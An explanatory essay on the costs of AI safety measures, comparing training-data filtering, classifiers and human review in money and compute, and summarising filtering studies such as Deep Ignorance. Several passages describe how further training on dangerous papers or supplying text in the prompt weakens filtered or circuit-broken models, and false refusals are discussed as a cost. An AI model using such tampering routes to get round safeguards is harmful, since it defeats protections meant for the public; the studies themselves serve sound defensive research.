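# How the cost structure of AI safety measures affects which ones labs adopt

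## What safety measures cost and when the bill arrives

A safety measure is anything an artificial intelligence (AI) lab does to make a model less likely to cause harm. Labs are companies that train their own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and MiniMax and Z.ai in China. A lab can remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run an automatic check on every message a user sends, and pay people to test the model and investigate suspicious accounts.

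Safety measures use money, computing power or working time, and a competitor may decide to go without them. Some measures use these resources once, before the model exists, and others use them every time a customer asks a question. Without knowing how a lab makes and sells a model, it is hard to say whether this difference in timing itself affects which measures labs adopt.

### How labs make and sell a model

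The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. A lab first collects and cleans an immense number of examples from across the internet. It then pretrains the model on them, which adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant, so the lab moves on to post-training. People write sample answers or rate the model's own, and the lab trains the model further to produce the kind of answers they prefer. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

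Inference means running the finished model. Every query occupies chips, and does so for longer if the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Labs sell inference through subscriptions to a chat service, or through an API that lets other companies send queries from their own software and charges them by volume. Some labs also publish a model's weights, which lets anyone run the model on their own machines. The lab doesn't pay for that inference and can't check it.

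Labs differ a good deal in how they divide computing spending between developing models and running them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and about $2.7 billion on inference. These figures are approximate because they rest on press reports of the company's projections and profit margin. Published accounts from MiniMax and Z.ai show a much smaller share going to inference. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on research and training in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $9 million and $183 million respectively in the first half. A safety measure that added 10% to inference computing would have cost Anthropic about $270 million over the year and Z.ai less than $1 million over six months.

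A lab's scale can also change fast. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion and it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Labs can apply safety measures at any stage of a model's development and use. Before pretraining, a lab can filter out documents that would teach the model dangerous skills. In post-training, it can reward harmless answers, or attack the model with trick requests and train it to resist them. At inference, it can run a classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless, on users' messages and the main model's replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, and notes that they need extra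 computing power. People can also oversee a model's decisions, but in a chat service with millions of users, the decisions come too quickly for anyone to approve each one.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the extra cost, lost performance or delay of a safer model compared with a less safe one of equal ability. An aligned model reliably does what people want of it. Wiktionary's entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Yudkowsky had argued that an aligned system would take longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders can't always take the fastest route.

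The wiki of LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, includes developers' time and extra computing in the alignment tax, along with lost performance. At one extreme, it says, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system makes it useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real cases fall somewhere between, and for these Christiano thinks the way forward is either to find companies and governments willing to accept the tax or to do research that lowers it.

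Technical papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores on a set of general tests:

*alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training*

If the alignment tax is measured as lost general performance, a model that falls from 70 points to 67 has a tax of three points, regardless of what the training cost or what the model costs to run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax this way, but it goes too far by making the loss inevitable. The tax can be negative, because alignment training has sometimes raised scores on standard tests, as Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Human judges even preferred a small version of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI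 had trained to follow instructions, to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Leike takes the broad view and distinguishes three taxes. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. It can be measured by how much more inference compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If a lab must generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must generate four answers on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. By the reasoning of the two-answer case it should be 30%, since the lab would have generated one of the four answers anyway.

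A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and human raters' pay. Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of this expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The third tax is time to deployment, the wait between a pretrained model and one aligned well enough to release. The wait was about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could later align a model within three months by reusing much of the data and code. Leike suspects that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

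*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had earlier drawn a similar division for competition between AI systems. It calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more "to build and/or operate", and date-competitive if it can exist about as soon. Which of these matters depends on the contest. If the first system to pass some threshold wins everything, a project with twice the capability at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In a slow economic contest, performance and cost decide the outcome and the date hardly matters.

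The two schemes are alike on performance and time but differ on money. Leike's development tax covers the expense of building an aligned model, whereas Kokotajlo's cost category combines building and operating expenses. A lab that knew only that a safety measure raised this combined cost by 5% could not tell whether the 5% would shrink or persist as it gained customers.

### Four ways of paying

A lab has to ask what would make it pay for a safety measure again. The costs fall into four types, depending on the answer.

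A one-off cost is one that a lab pays once, for a dataset or a tool, and spreads over everything it builds with it. The standard example is filtering training text, which may be expensive, but the lab can train several models on the same filtered text.

A lab pays a per-run cost each time it trains a model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes VaccineBooster, a training method that makes a model's safety training harder to undo if a customer later trains the model on harmful examples. Each step of the method takes about four times as much computing as an ordinary safety training step, while inference costs the same as before. The paper describes this overhead as "paid once", which is right for any single model, but a lab pays it again for each additional model it aligns.

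A per-query cost recurs with every use. The clearest example is a classifier that reads each message, since its work roughly doubles when traffic doubles. The last type, review cost, is the continuing expense of people who label, test, investigate or decide, such as staff who read conversations that an automatic monitor has flagged. It depends more on staff hours than on computing power.

A single safety measure can combine several types of cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), from the group Geodesic Research, tested adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data. Writing the documents is a one-off cost, and training on them is a per-run cost. In one version the per-run cost was small because the added text took up only the final 1% of the base model's training.

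| Type of cost | What makes the lab pay again | Example | Nearest of Leike's taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | A new dataset or tool | Filtering the training text | Development, and time to deployment if the release has to wait |
| Per-run | Another model to train | VaccineBooster's extra computing | Development, and time to deployment if training takes longer |
| Per-query | Another query | A classifier on every message | No exact match; closest to a performance tax in computing terms |
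| Review | More hours of human work | Staff who read flagged conversations | Development before release; no clear place afterwards |

The gaps in the last column all concern costs that arise during use. Leike discusses the process of turning a pretrained model into an aligned one, which doesn't include a classifier that runs for as long as the product is on sale. The classifier's computing could count as a performance tax, because he measures that tax in extra inference, but the term would then cover both a model that has become worse at its job and a model that is as good as before but has a second model running beside it. Leike also remarks that development costs barely depend on the size of the model, but this doesn't settle how they compare with costs that depend on traffic, since a small model can have many users.

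His performance tax does capture losses in quality that the four types would miss if they covered only spending. Suppose safety training leaves a model slightly worse at mathematics. The lab paid for the training once, but every customer with a mathematical question gets a worse answer, and if the lab makes up the loss with extra computing, it pays for that on each query. False refusals, in which a safety measure blocks a harmless request, also recur with use, however the lab paid for the measure. VaccineBooster's claim to leave inference costs unchanged therefore holds in full only if the quality of the answers doesn't fall.

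*Alignment Pretraining* also explicitly links cost to adoption, saying that labs are more likely to use a technique with a low safety tax, which it measures by how complicated the technique is to implement and how much general ability the model loses. The paper assumes this link in its discussion and doesn't test it experimentally. Its measure leaves out the cost of running a technique, which is reasonable for changes to the training data because they add no computation when the model answers a query. Applied to safety measures in general, though, it would assign the same safety tax to a filter on the training text and a classifier run on every message if they were equally simple to implement and had the same effect on the model's abilities.

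### Fixed and marginal cost

The distinction missing from that rule is an ordinary one in business. A café buys its espresso machine once and uses up beans with every cup. The machine is a fixed cost, the same whether the café sells ten cups or ten thousand. The beans are a marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more cup. When trade is slow the machine weighs heavily on each sale; when there is a queue out of the door it hardly counts, while the beans cost about what they always did. For a safety measure the sum is:

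*cost per query = fixed cost ÷ number of queries + marginal cost*

Which safety measure costs less can depend on how many queries a model handles. Suppose, for illustration, that filtering the training text costs a lab $5 million and a classifier costs 0.05 cents per query. Over a billion queries, the classifier costs $500,000, a tenth as much as the filtering. At 10 billion queries the two cost the same, and at 100 billion the classifier costs $50 million, ten times as much as the filtering.

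Whether a cost is fixed or marginal depends on which activity the lab is expanding. A cost incurred once per training run doesn't rise with the number of queries, but it does rise with each new model the lab trains. Review costs include both kinds. Testing a model before release costs the same however many people later use it, but the lab must hire more investigators as more accounts are flagged.

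A growing lab may not prefer fixed costs. It has to pay for filtering, a fixed cost, before it knows whether the model will sell, whereas the cost of a classifier rises only as customers arrive, and their payments can cover it. The lab can also cut the cost of a classifier by restricting it to the riskiest traffic or switching it off. And if a lab thinks a danger is serious enough, or a law requires it to act, it may pay for a safety measure whether the cost is fixed or rises with use.

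Effectiveness complicates the comparison further, because safety measures that labs pay for differently usually also differ in what they do. Filtering can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, which is especially important if the lab intends to publish the weights. A classifier can't protect a model that runs on someone else's machine, but the lab can update it when a new kind of attack appears, without retraining the main model. If labs favour one over the other, they may be choosing what works for them, so the preference alone wouldn't show that the way they pay for a safety measure affects whether they adopt it.

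## How to put different costs on one scale

Researchers usually report the cost of a safety measure as overhead, the extra computing it needs as a percentage of some base. For a filter on training text, the base is the computing used to train the model. For a classifier, it is the inference a lab runs for its customers. A lab can't compare 0.83% of one with 1% of the other until it converts both to the same unit. Money is the most convenient unit because wages and lost sales are already measured in it.

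### From a percentage to a sum of money

The lab should first state what a percentage is measured against. An extra 5% of "training compute" might mean 5% of the compute used for the run that produced the released model, for post-training, or for all of the lab's research. These amounts can differ by a factor of ten.

The next step is to multiply the percentage by what the base costs over the model's commercial life, the time from release until the lab replaces it. Training is paid for once, but serving costs add up for as long as the model is on sale, which may not be long. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put the life of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about four months, from its release in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it in December. They estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its products in that time and spent about $4 billion on inference.

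Some papers give costs in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to money using the hourly price of a GPU, the type of chip on which labs commonly train models:

*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour*

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a lab achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and a chip price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, so the same number of operations costs more there. A safety measure that adds 5% to a lab's FLOP may therefore add more than 5% to its bill.

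Once every part is in money, the sum is:

*total = one-off cost + (per-run cost × runs) + (per-query cost × queries) + (hours reviewed × wage)*

The lab also counts the profit it loses if customers leave because the model is weaker or refuses too much, or if it has to release the model late.

### An invented lab

The lab in this example is imaginary, but the overheads of its filter and classifiers match figures that developers have reported for real systems. The lab spends $500 million on training a model and $2 billion on serving it for a year. The model handles 10 billion queries that year, each made up of one user message and the model's reply, so each query costs 20 cents to serve.

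| Safety measure | Overhead or workload | Base | Cost over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the training text | 0.83% | $500 million of training | $4.15 million |
| Change to the training method | 5% | $500 million of training | $25 million |
| Expensive classifier | 23.7% | $2 billion of serving | $474 million |
| Cheap classifier | 1% | $2 billion of serving | $20 million |
| Human review | 0.05% of exchanges, three minutes each, $40 an hour | 10 billion exchanges | $10 million |

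The reviewers read 5 million exchanges, which takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 people working full time. Adopting the filter, the training change, the cheap classifier and the review costs the lab about $59 million, or 2.4% of its $2.5 billion computing bill. Using the expensive classifier instead raises the total to $513 million, or 20.5%. The choice of classifier affects this lab's budget far more than everything else in the table.

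The review figure is the most sensitive to the assumptions, because it depends on the number of exchanges, not on what they cost to serve. If an exchange cost 1 cent instead of 20, the same $2 billion would pay for 200 billion of them. The classifiers would cost the same, but reading 0.05% of the exchanges would cost $200 million.

Estimating the cost of lost sales also requires an assumption about revenue. Suppose the lab earns $3 billion in revenue on the $2 billion it spends on serving, the ratio Sevilla and colleagues estimate for OpenAI during GPT-5's life. If false refusals drive away 0.5% of sales, the lab loses $15 million in revenue. It saves up to $10 million if it can cut its computing to match, so the net loss is between $5 million and $15 million.

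Releasing the model late can cost more. If rivals will make it obsolete on a fixed date, regardless of when the lab releases it, a week's delay costs the lab up to $19 million in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving). That is nearly as much as the cheap classifier costs in a year. The real loss would be smaller, because most customers would keep paying for the lab's previous model during that week. For OpenAI in late 2025, with sales of about $1.5 billion a month and a gross margin of about 30%, the same calculation gives a maximum of roughly $100 million a week.

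### When the filter and the cheap classifier cost the same

The filter costs $4.15 million however many people use the model. The cheap classifier costs 1% of the serving bill, so it reaches $4.15 million when that bill reaches $415 million. If serving costs $2 billion a year, this takes about two and a half months. If the lab withdrew the model sooner, the classifier would cost less than the filter.

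Expressing this result as a ratio makes it apply to labs of any size. Dividing the filter's overhead by the classifier's gives 0.83, so the filter is cheaper for any lab that spends more than 83 cents on serving for each dollar it spends on training.

Changing the assumptions moves this point a good deal:

- If the lab trains three models on the same filtered text, each needs a serving bill of only $138 million before the filter becomes the cheaper choice.
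- Against the expensive classifier, the filter is cheaper once serving passes $17.5 million, which takes this lab about three days.
- The 5% training change matches the cheap classifier only at a serving bill of $2.5 billion, or 15 months of sales.

The last case matters because labs replace their models quickly. If this lab's model lasted four months, as GPT-5 did, the cheap classifier would cost about $7 million over the model's life, while the training change would still cost $25 million. A lab that released three such models in a year would spend $75 million on the training change, compared with $20 million on the classifier. Rapid replacement therefore favours measures whose costs grow with use over measures whose costs recur with each training run. It weakens the case for a filter much less, provided that the lab can reuse the filtered text.

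### Percentages that mislead

Suppose a lab reports that safety checks take up 16% of its total compute. That total includes the checks, so everything else makes up 84%, and the checks add 16 ÷ 84, or 19%, to it. Comparing the 16% directly with the compute-intensive classifier's 23.7% would suggest that the checks add a third less compute, but on a common base they add a fifth less. If the invented lab treated the 16% as an addition to its $2 billion serving bill, it would budget $320 million for checks that cost $381 million.

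The 40% tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* comes from a similar mistake, and a reader of the post corrected the figure to 30%. On a serving bill of $2 billion, the difference is $200 million.

A huge percentage tax may also be a modest cost if it applies to a small expense. Leike imagines using AI systems to do alignment research that would normally cost 1% of a new model's development budget. A 1,000% tax would make this work eleven times as expensive, but it would still cost only 11% of that budget.

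Development and serving costs are the easiest to confuse. In the invented lab, the training change has five times the overhead of the cheap classifier but costs only a quarter more. The filter has almost the same overhead as the cheap classifier, yet the classifier costs nearly five times as much. Leike was referring to inference when he suggested that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Adding 10% to inference would cost this lab $200 million. Adding 10% to training would cost $50 million, and customers would notice only if it raised the price or delayed the release.

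### How real labs divide their computing

The invented lab's two bills are close to OpenAI's in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, excluding Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on computing for research and development. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research.

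The invented lab has no such research bill. If it had one of $4.5 billion, the prices of the filter and the classifiers wouldn't change, but the $59 million package would fall from 2.4% of the lab's computing bill to 0.8%. Applying a percentage to the wrong base would also produce a larger error. A lab that applied the filter's 0.83% to its whole $5 billion of research and training would get $41.5 million, about twice the cost of the cheap classifier, and would wrongly conclude that the filter was the more expensive of the two. The right base for the training change is harder to choose, because the lab may have to use the new method in its experiments as well. If it used the method in all of them, the 5% would come to $250 million.

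Final runs also used a minority of research and development computing at the two Chinese labs that Denain and Wu examined, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Combining these shares with the labs' published inference spending gives a rough test of the 83-cent rule.

| Lab and period | Final training runs | Serving | Filter at 0.83% | Classifier at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $480 million | $1.8 billion | $4 million | $18 million |
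| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $32 million | at least $38 million | $260,000 | at least $380,000 |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $27 million | at most $18 million | $220,000 | at most $180,000 |

MiniMax's serving figure is a minimum because it covers only nine months of the year. Z.ai's is double what it spent in the first half of 2025, so it is a maximum unless its serving bill had been falling. The estimates for final runs are uncertain too, and MiniMax's include video models, to which a text filter wouldn't apply. Still, which measure is cheaper varies from lab to lab. The filter is much cheaper for OpenAI and somewhat cheaper for MiniMax, but the classifier probably costs less for Z.ai, which had little traffic for the size of its training runs. Anthropic hasn't published how much it spends on final runs, but on the 2025 figures of $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion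 for inference, the classifier would be cheaper only if final runs took more than 79% of the $4.1 billion.

More recent figures give the filter a larger cost advantage at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate its inference spending at $8.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also describes the split that year as roughly even. A 1% classifier on all this traffic would have cost $88 million. If final runs still took about a tenth of research and development computing, the filter would have cost about $7.5 million. The classifier would therefore have cost about twelve times as much as the filter, up from about four times on the earlier figures. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that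 goes on inference, the 1% classifier will cost $250 million and the expensive one $5.9 billion.

A company's accounts are a poor substitute for these estimates. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), leaked documents put OpenAI's research and development at $19.18 billion in 2025 and its cost of revenue at $7.5 billion. Research spending covers salaries as well as chips, so the ratio of about two and a half to one doesn't show how OpenAI divided its computing between development and serving. Sevilla and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI counts the inference it gives to free users as a marketing expense. A classifier has to read free users' messages too, so its overhead should be calculated on all inference, including any that is counted as marketing.

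Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing has similar limits. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing how many tokens its models process or what each token costs. Tokens are small pieces of text, and Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. Without these numbers, outsiders can't work out a per-query cost from the filing.

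The filing does show why revenue is a bad base. Anthropic took in about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The cost of a safety measure that used 1% of its computing would have fallen from about 1.4% of revenue to 0.5% between those quarters, even though the measure was no cheaper to run. In the third quarter, the cost would have risen to about 0.6% of revenue, because computing costs grew faster than sales.

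### The price of computing a lab has already bought

All these calculations value a classifier's computing at the average price the lab pays, but the price of a little more computing can be very different. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Strauss and O'Reilly note, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. Of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully lists, Anthropic must pay about 70% whether or not it uses the capacity.

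If some of those chips are idle, a classifier can run on them at almost no extra cost. If they are all busy, the lab has to buy more computing at short notice or serve fewer customers. Short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals, according to a statement from Anthropic quoted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic spent $5 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending was the main reason the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

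If the invented lab couldn't buy more computing, the cheap classifier would displace about 1% of its exchanges and lose it $30 million of its $3 billion revenue, compared with the $20 million cost in the table. The expensive classifier would displace 19% of exchanges and lose the lab about $575 million. These figures assume that every exchange brings in the same revenue, but a lab short of chips would probably restrict its free service first. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving free users took 40–50% of OpenAI's inference computing in 2025. With a similar mix of users, the invented lab could make room for even the expensive classifier by cutting its free service by a little under half, and would lose only the revenue those users might have brought in later.

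## Filtering the training data: a cost paid once

The invented lab's 0.83% filtering overhead comes from a real experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text about dangerous biology from a training set and then trained language models from scratch on the rest. They wanted a safety measure for models with published weights. Users can train such a model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it something it never learned is harder.

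### A keyword list and a small classifier

The group needed a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that it could discuss openly, so it chose WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is closely related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The test's makers had also labelled 24,453 scientific papers as covering this material.

The filter runs a cheap check on every document and a more expensive one on the few that look suspicious. To build the cheap check, the group had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out technical terms from the labelled papers and then confirm that each term related to biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. A program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of documents passed this check, which ran on ordinary processors and cost very little.

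The other 8.42% went to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the group had trained to distinguish the dangerous topics from general biology and other text. It gave each document a probability of being unsafe, and the pipeline discarded documents that scored above a threshold.

The group then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were higher-quality text. It compared an unfiltered model with several filtered ones:

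| Filter | Share of training compute | Score on WMDP-Bio (chance is 25%) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only, discarding every flagged document | under 0.61% | 35.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list only, with the classifier added for the final 50 billion tokens | 0.61% | 34.0% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 0.83% | 35.3% | 57.4% |

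These WMDP-Bio scores cover only questions whose answers are hard to guess from the wording. When the models had to answer without seeing the options, the three filtered models scored 24–27%, which is about chance, and the unfiltered model scored 36%. The most expensive filter did no better than the one at 0.61%. The general scores barely changed, although the keyword list on its own lowered the model's score by half a point.

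To test resistance to tampering, the group trained the models further on the labelled papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, failed after much less of the same training, and even training on Wikipedia articles weakened it.

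Resistance on this scale won't stop a determined attacker. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the model's original training data, and anyone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data would be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

Filtering did badly when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. Given the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This is a serious weakness now that models can find such text by searching the web. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences held up when the group both supplied the text and trained the model on dangerous papers.

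Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be rude or compliant without any precise facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find.

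### Why the share falls as models grow

The 0.83% is the filter's compute, 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, divided by the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used to train one model. About 70% of the filter's compute went to building it, mainly to running Llama 3.3 70B to produce training examples for the classifier. The other 30%, or about 0.25% of training compute, went to running the finished filter on the whole training set.

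A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. Training takes at least six, and it took 8.32 in these runs, partly because the group repeated some calculations to save memory. So:

*running the filter ≈ 2 × filter's parameters × tokens the filter reads*

*training the model ≈ 8.32 × model's parameters × tokens in the training set*

If the filter always reads the same fraction of the text, the costs of running it and training the model both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The filter's share of the cost therefore depends on its size relative to the model, and making the model ten times larger with the same filter cuts that share to a tenth. The cost of building the filter is fixed, so its share shrinks whether the lab adds parameters or text.

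FLOP counts understate the cost of filtering, however. The filtering run used 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost $4,300 to $8,600 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so training one of these models would take 25,000 to 58,000 chip-hours at the 15–35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. Filtering therefore took 5–12% as much chip time as training. Its share of chip time is higher than its share of FLOP because it used less than 1% of the chips' capacity. The chips may have sat idle for much of the run while ordinary processors searched and loaded the text, a delay that a lab with good engineers could reduce.

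The table below applies both measures to larger models and training sets. Only the first row is from the experiment, and the rest assume the same filter running at the same speed.

| Model | Training text | Filter's share of FLOP | Filter's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion tokens | 0.83% | 5–12% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.30% | 5–12% |
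| 69 billion parameters | 550 billion tokens | 0.08% | 0.5–1.2% |
| 69 billion parameters | 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.03% | 0.5–1.2% |

The invented lab's 0.83% is within the range calculated from chip time for a 69-billion-parameter model. But $500 million would train a much larger model, so the filter's true share of the training cost would be lower. The break-even point would then fall below 83 cents of serving per dollar of training, and the filter would be cheaper than the 1% classifier for more labs.

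All this assumes that a small filter is good enough for a large model. Running a classifier as large as the model on every document would take about a quarter as much compute as training. Running it on only 8% of the text would still take 2%, and neither share would fall as the model grew.

### Larger filters and finer ones

Anthropic has tested whether a larger classifier is worth paying for. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on the artificial test documents, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, but a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94.

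Chen and colleagues also tried a cascade in which the small model passed suspicious documents to Sonnet. Models trained on the text it filtered had slightly more knowledge of CBRN weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect the cascade failed because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Sonnet had done well. They chose the small classifier alone, which was cheaper and worked better.

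That filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. By the same measure, the filter at 0.61% in *Deep Ignorance* removed half. Neither result is strong evidence of how filtering would affect the best current models, because the unfiltered models in both experiments had little dangerous knowledge.

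A filter can also work on single tokens, which spares the harmless parts of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to leave the rest of biology intact. Their classifier labeled each word in context, since "virus" has different meanings in medicine and computer security. During training, they either prevented the model from learning from the medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank.

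Blanking out tokens weakened the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, so much in medicine that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with 1/7,000 of the training compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting training compute about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size. The token-filtered models did no better than chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and about as well in other subjects.

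Running a classifier on every token takes more compute than running it on the 8% that a keyword list picks out. Rathi and Radford's classifier combines a model that processes text forwards with one that processes it backwards. By the formula above, with six operations per parameter per token for training, running it would add about 4–8% to the compute for a 1.8-billion-parameter model, depending on whether its stated size of 224 million parameters covers both models or only one. For a 70-billion-parameter model it would add 0.1–0.2%. The finer filter would therefore also take little extra compute at that scale, but its advantage may not hold for models so much larger than those in the experiment.

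### What the compute figure leaves out

The *Deep Ignorance* group didn't have to pay for its expert labels because WMDP's makers had already published them. The $200,000 those makers spent also covered other subjects, but it is more than 20 times the chip rental for the filtering run. A lab that filtered for real weapons knowledge would need specialists to decide which details matter, and other specialists for computer security. Language models can do some of the labelling, as they did for Rathi and Radford, but when the pair deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold compensated for poor labels but weakened the model's overall performance.

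The second hidden drawback is that filtering removes legitimate knowledge. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but more than half of what it flagged there was harmless. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage in ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering security knowledge has the same problem, since the facts that help an attacker exploit a flaw also help a programmer fix it.

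Knowledge lost to filtering costs the lab money for as long as it sells the model. For the invented lab, losing about 0.4% of its sales would reduce profit by as much as the filter itself cost, even if the lab no longer had to pay for the computing those customers used. A biology filter might lose fewer sales than that. A filter on hacking techniques would be riskier for a lab that sells mainly to programmers.

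Finding out whether a filter works is also expensive. Chen and colleagues had to train models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. No lab would train a second $500 million model just for comparison, so labs have to test the filter on small models and hope the result carries over.

If the result doesn't carry over, the remedy depends on whether the filter removed too much or too little. Removing too much is fairly easy to correct. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, which suggests that a developer could teach the missing material later without starting again. Nobody has a comparable remedy for a filter that removed too little. Methods for making a model forget tend to fail after a little further training, so a lab would have to rely on other safety measures or retrain the model, which would cost the invented lab about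 120 times as much as the filter.

A lab also can't give a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to approved scientists without training twice. For the largest models, the cost would be "prohibitive", according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The post describes an alternative called GRAM, which stores each dangerous subject in a separate part of the network that the lab can delete. A single training run with four such parts can yield 16 versions of a model. GRAM matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic hasn't used it in a product. Rathi and Radford's finding suggests that a lab could instead train one filtered model and then teach a copy the missing material.

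Finally, a lab may have to filter more than once, because its training text and its definition of dangerous content can both change. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, and some of the model's data dates from August 2026, less than a month before release. A lab can run its existing filter on only the new documents. If a fifth of the text in *Deep Ignorance* had been new, filtering that fifth would have taken about 0.05% of training compute. But if the lab changes its mind about what is dangerous, it has to scan everything again and perhaps pay for new labels.

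### What labs say they filter

OpenAI has given the clearest account of filtering in a released model. It removed some CBRN material from the training data of gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues add in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology datasets.

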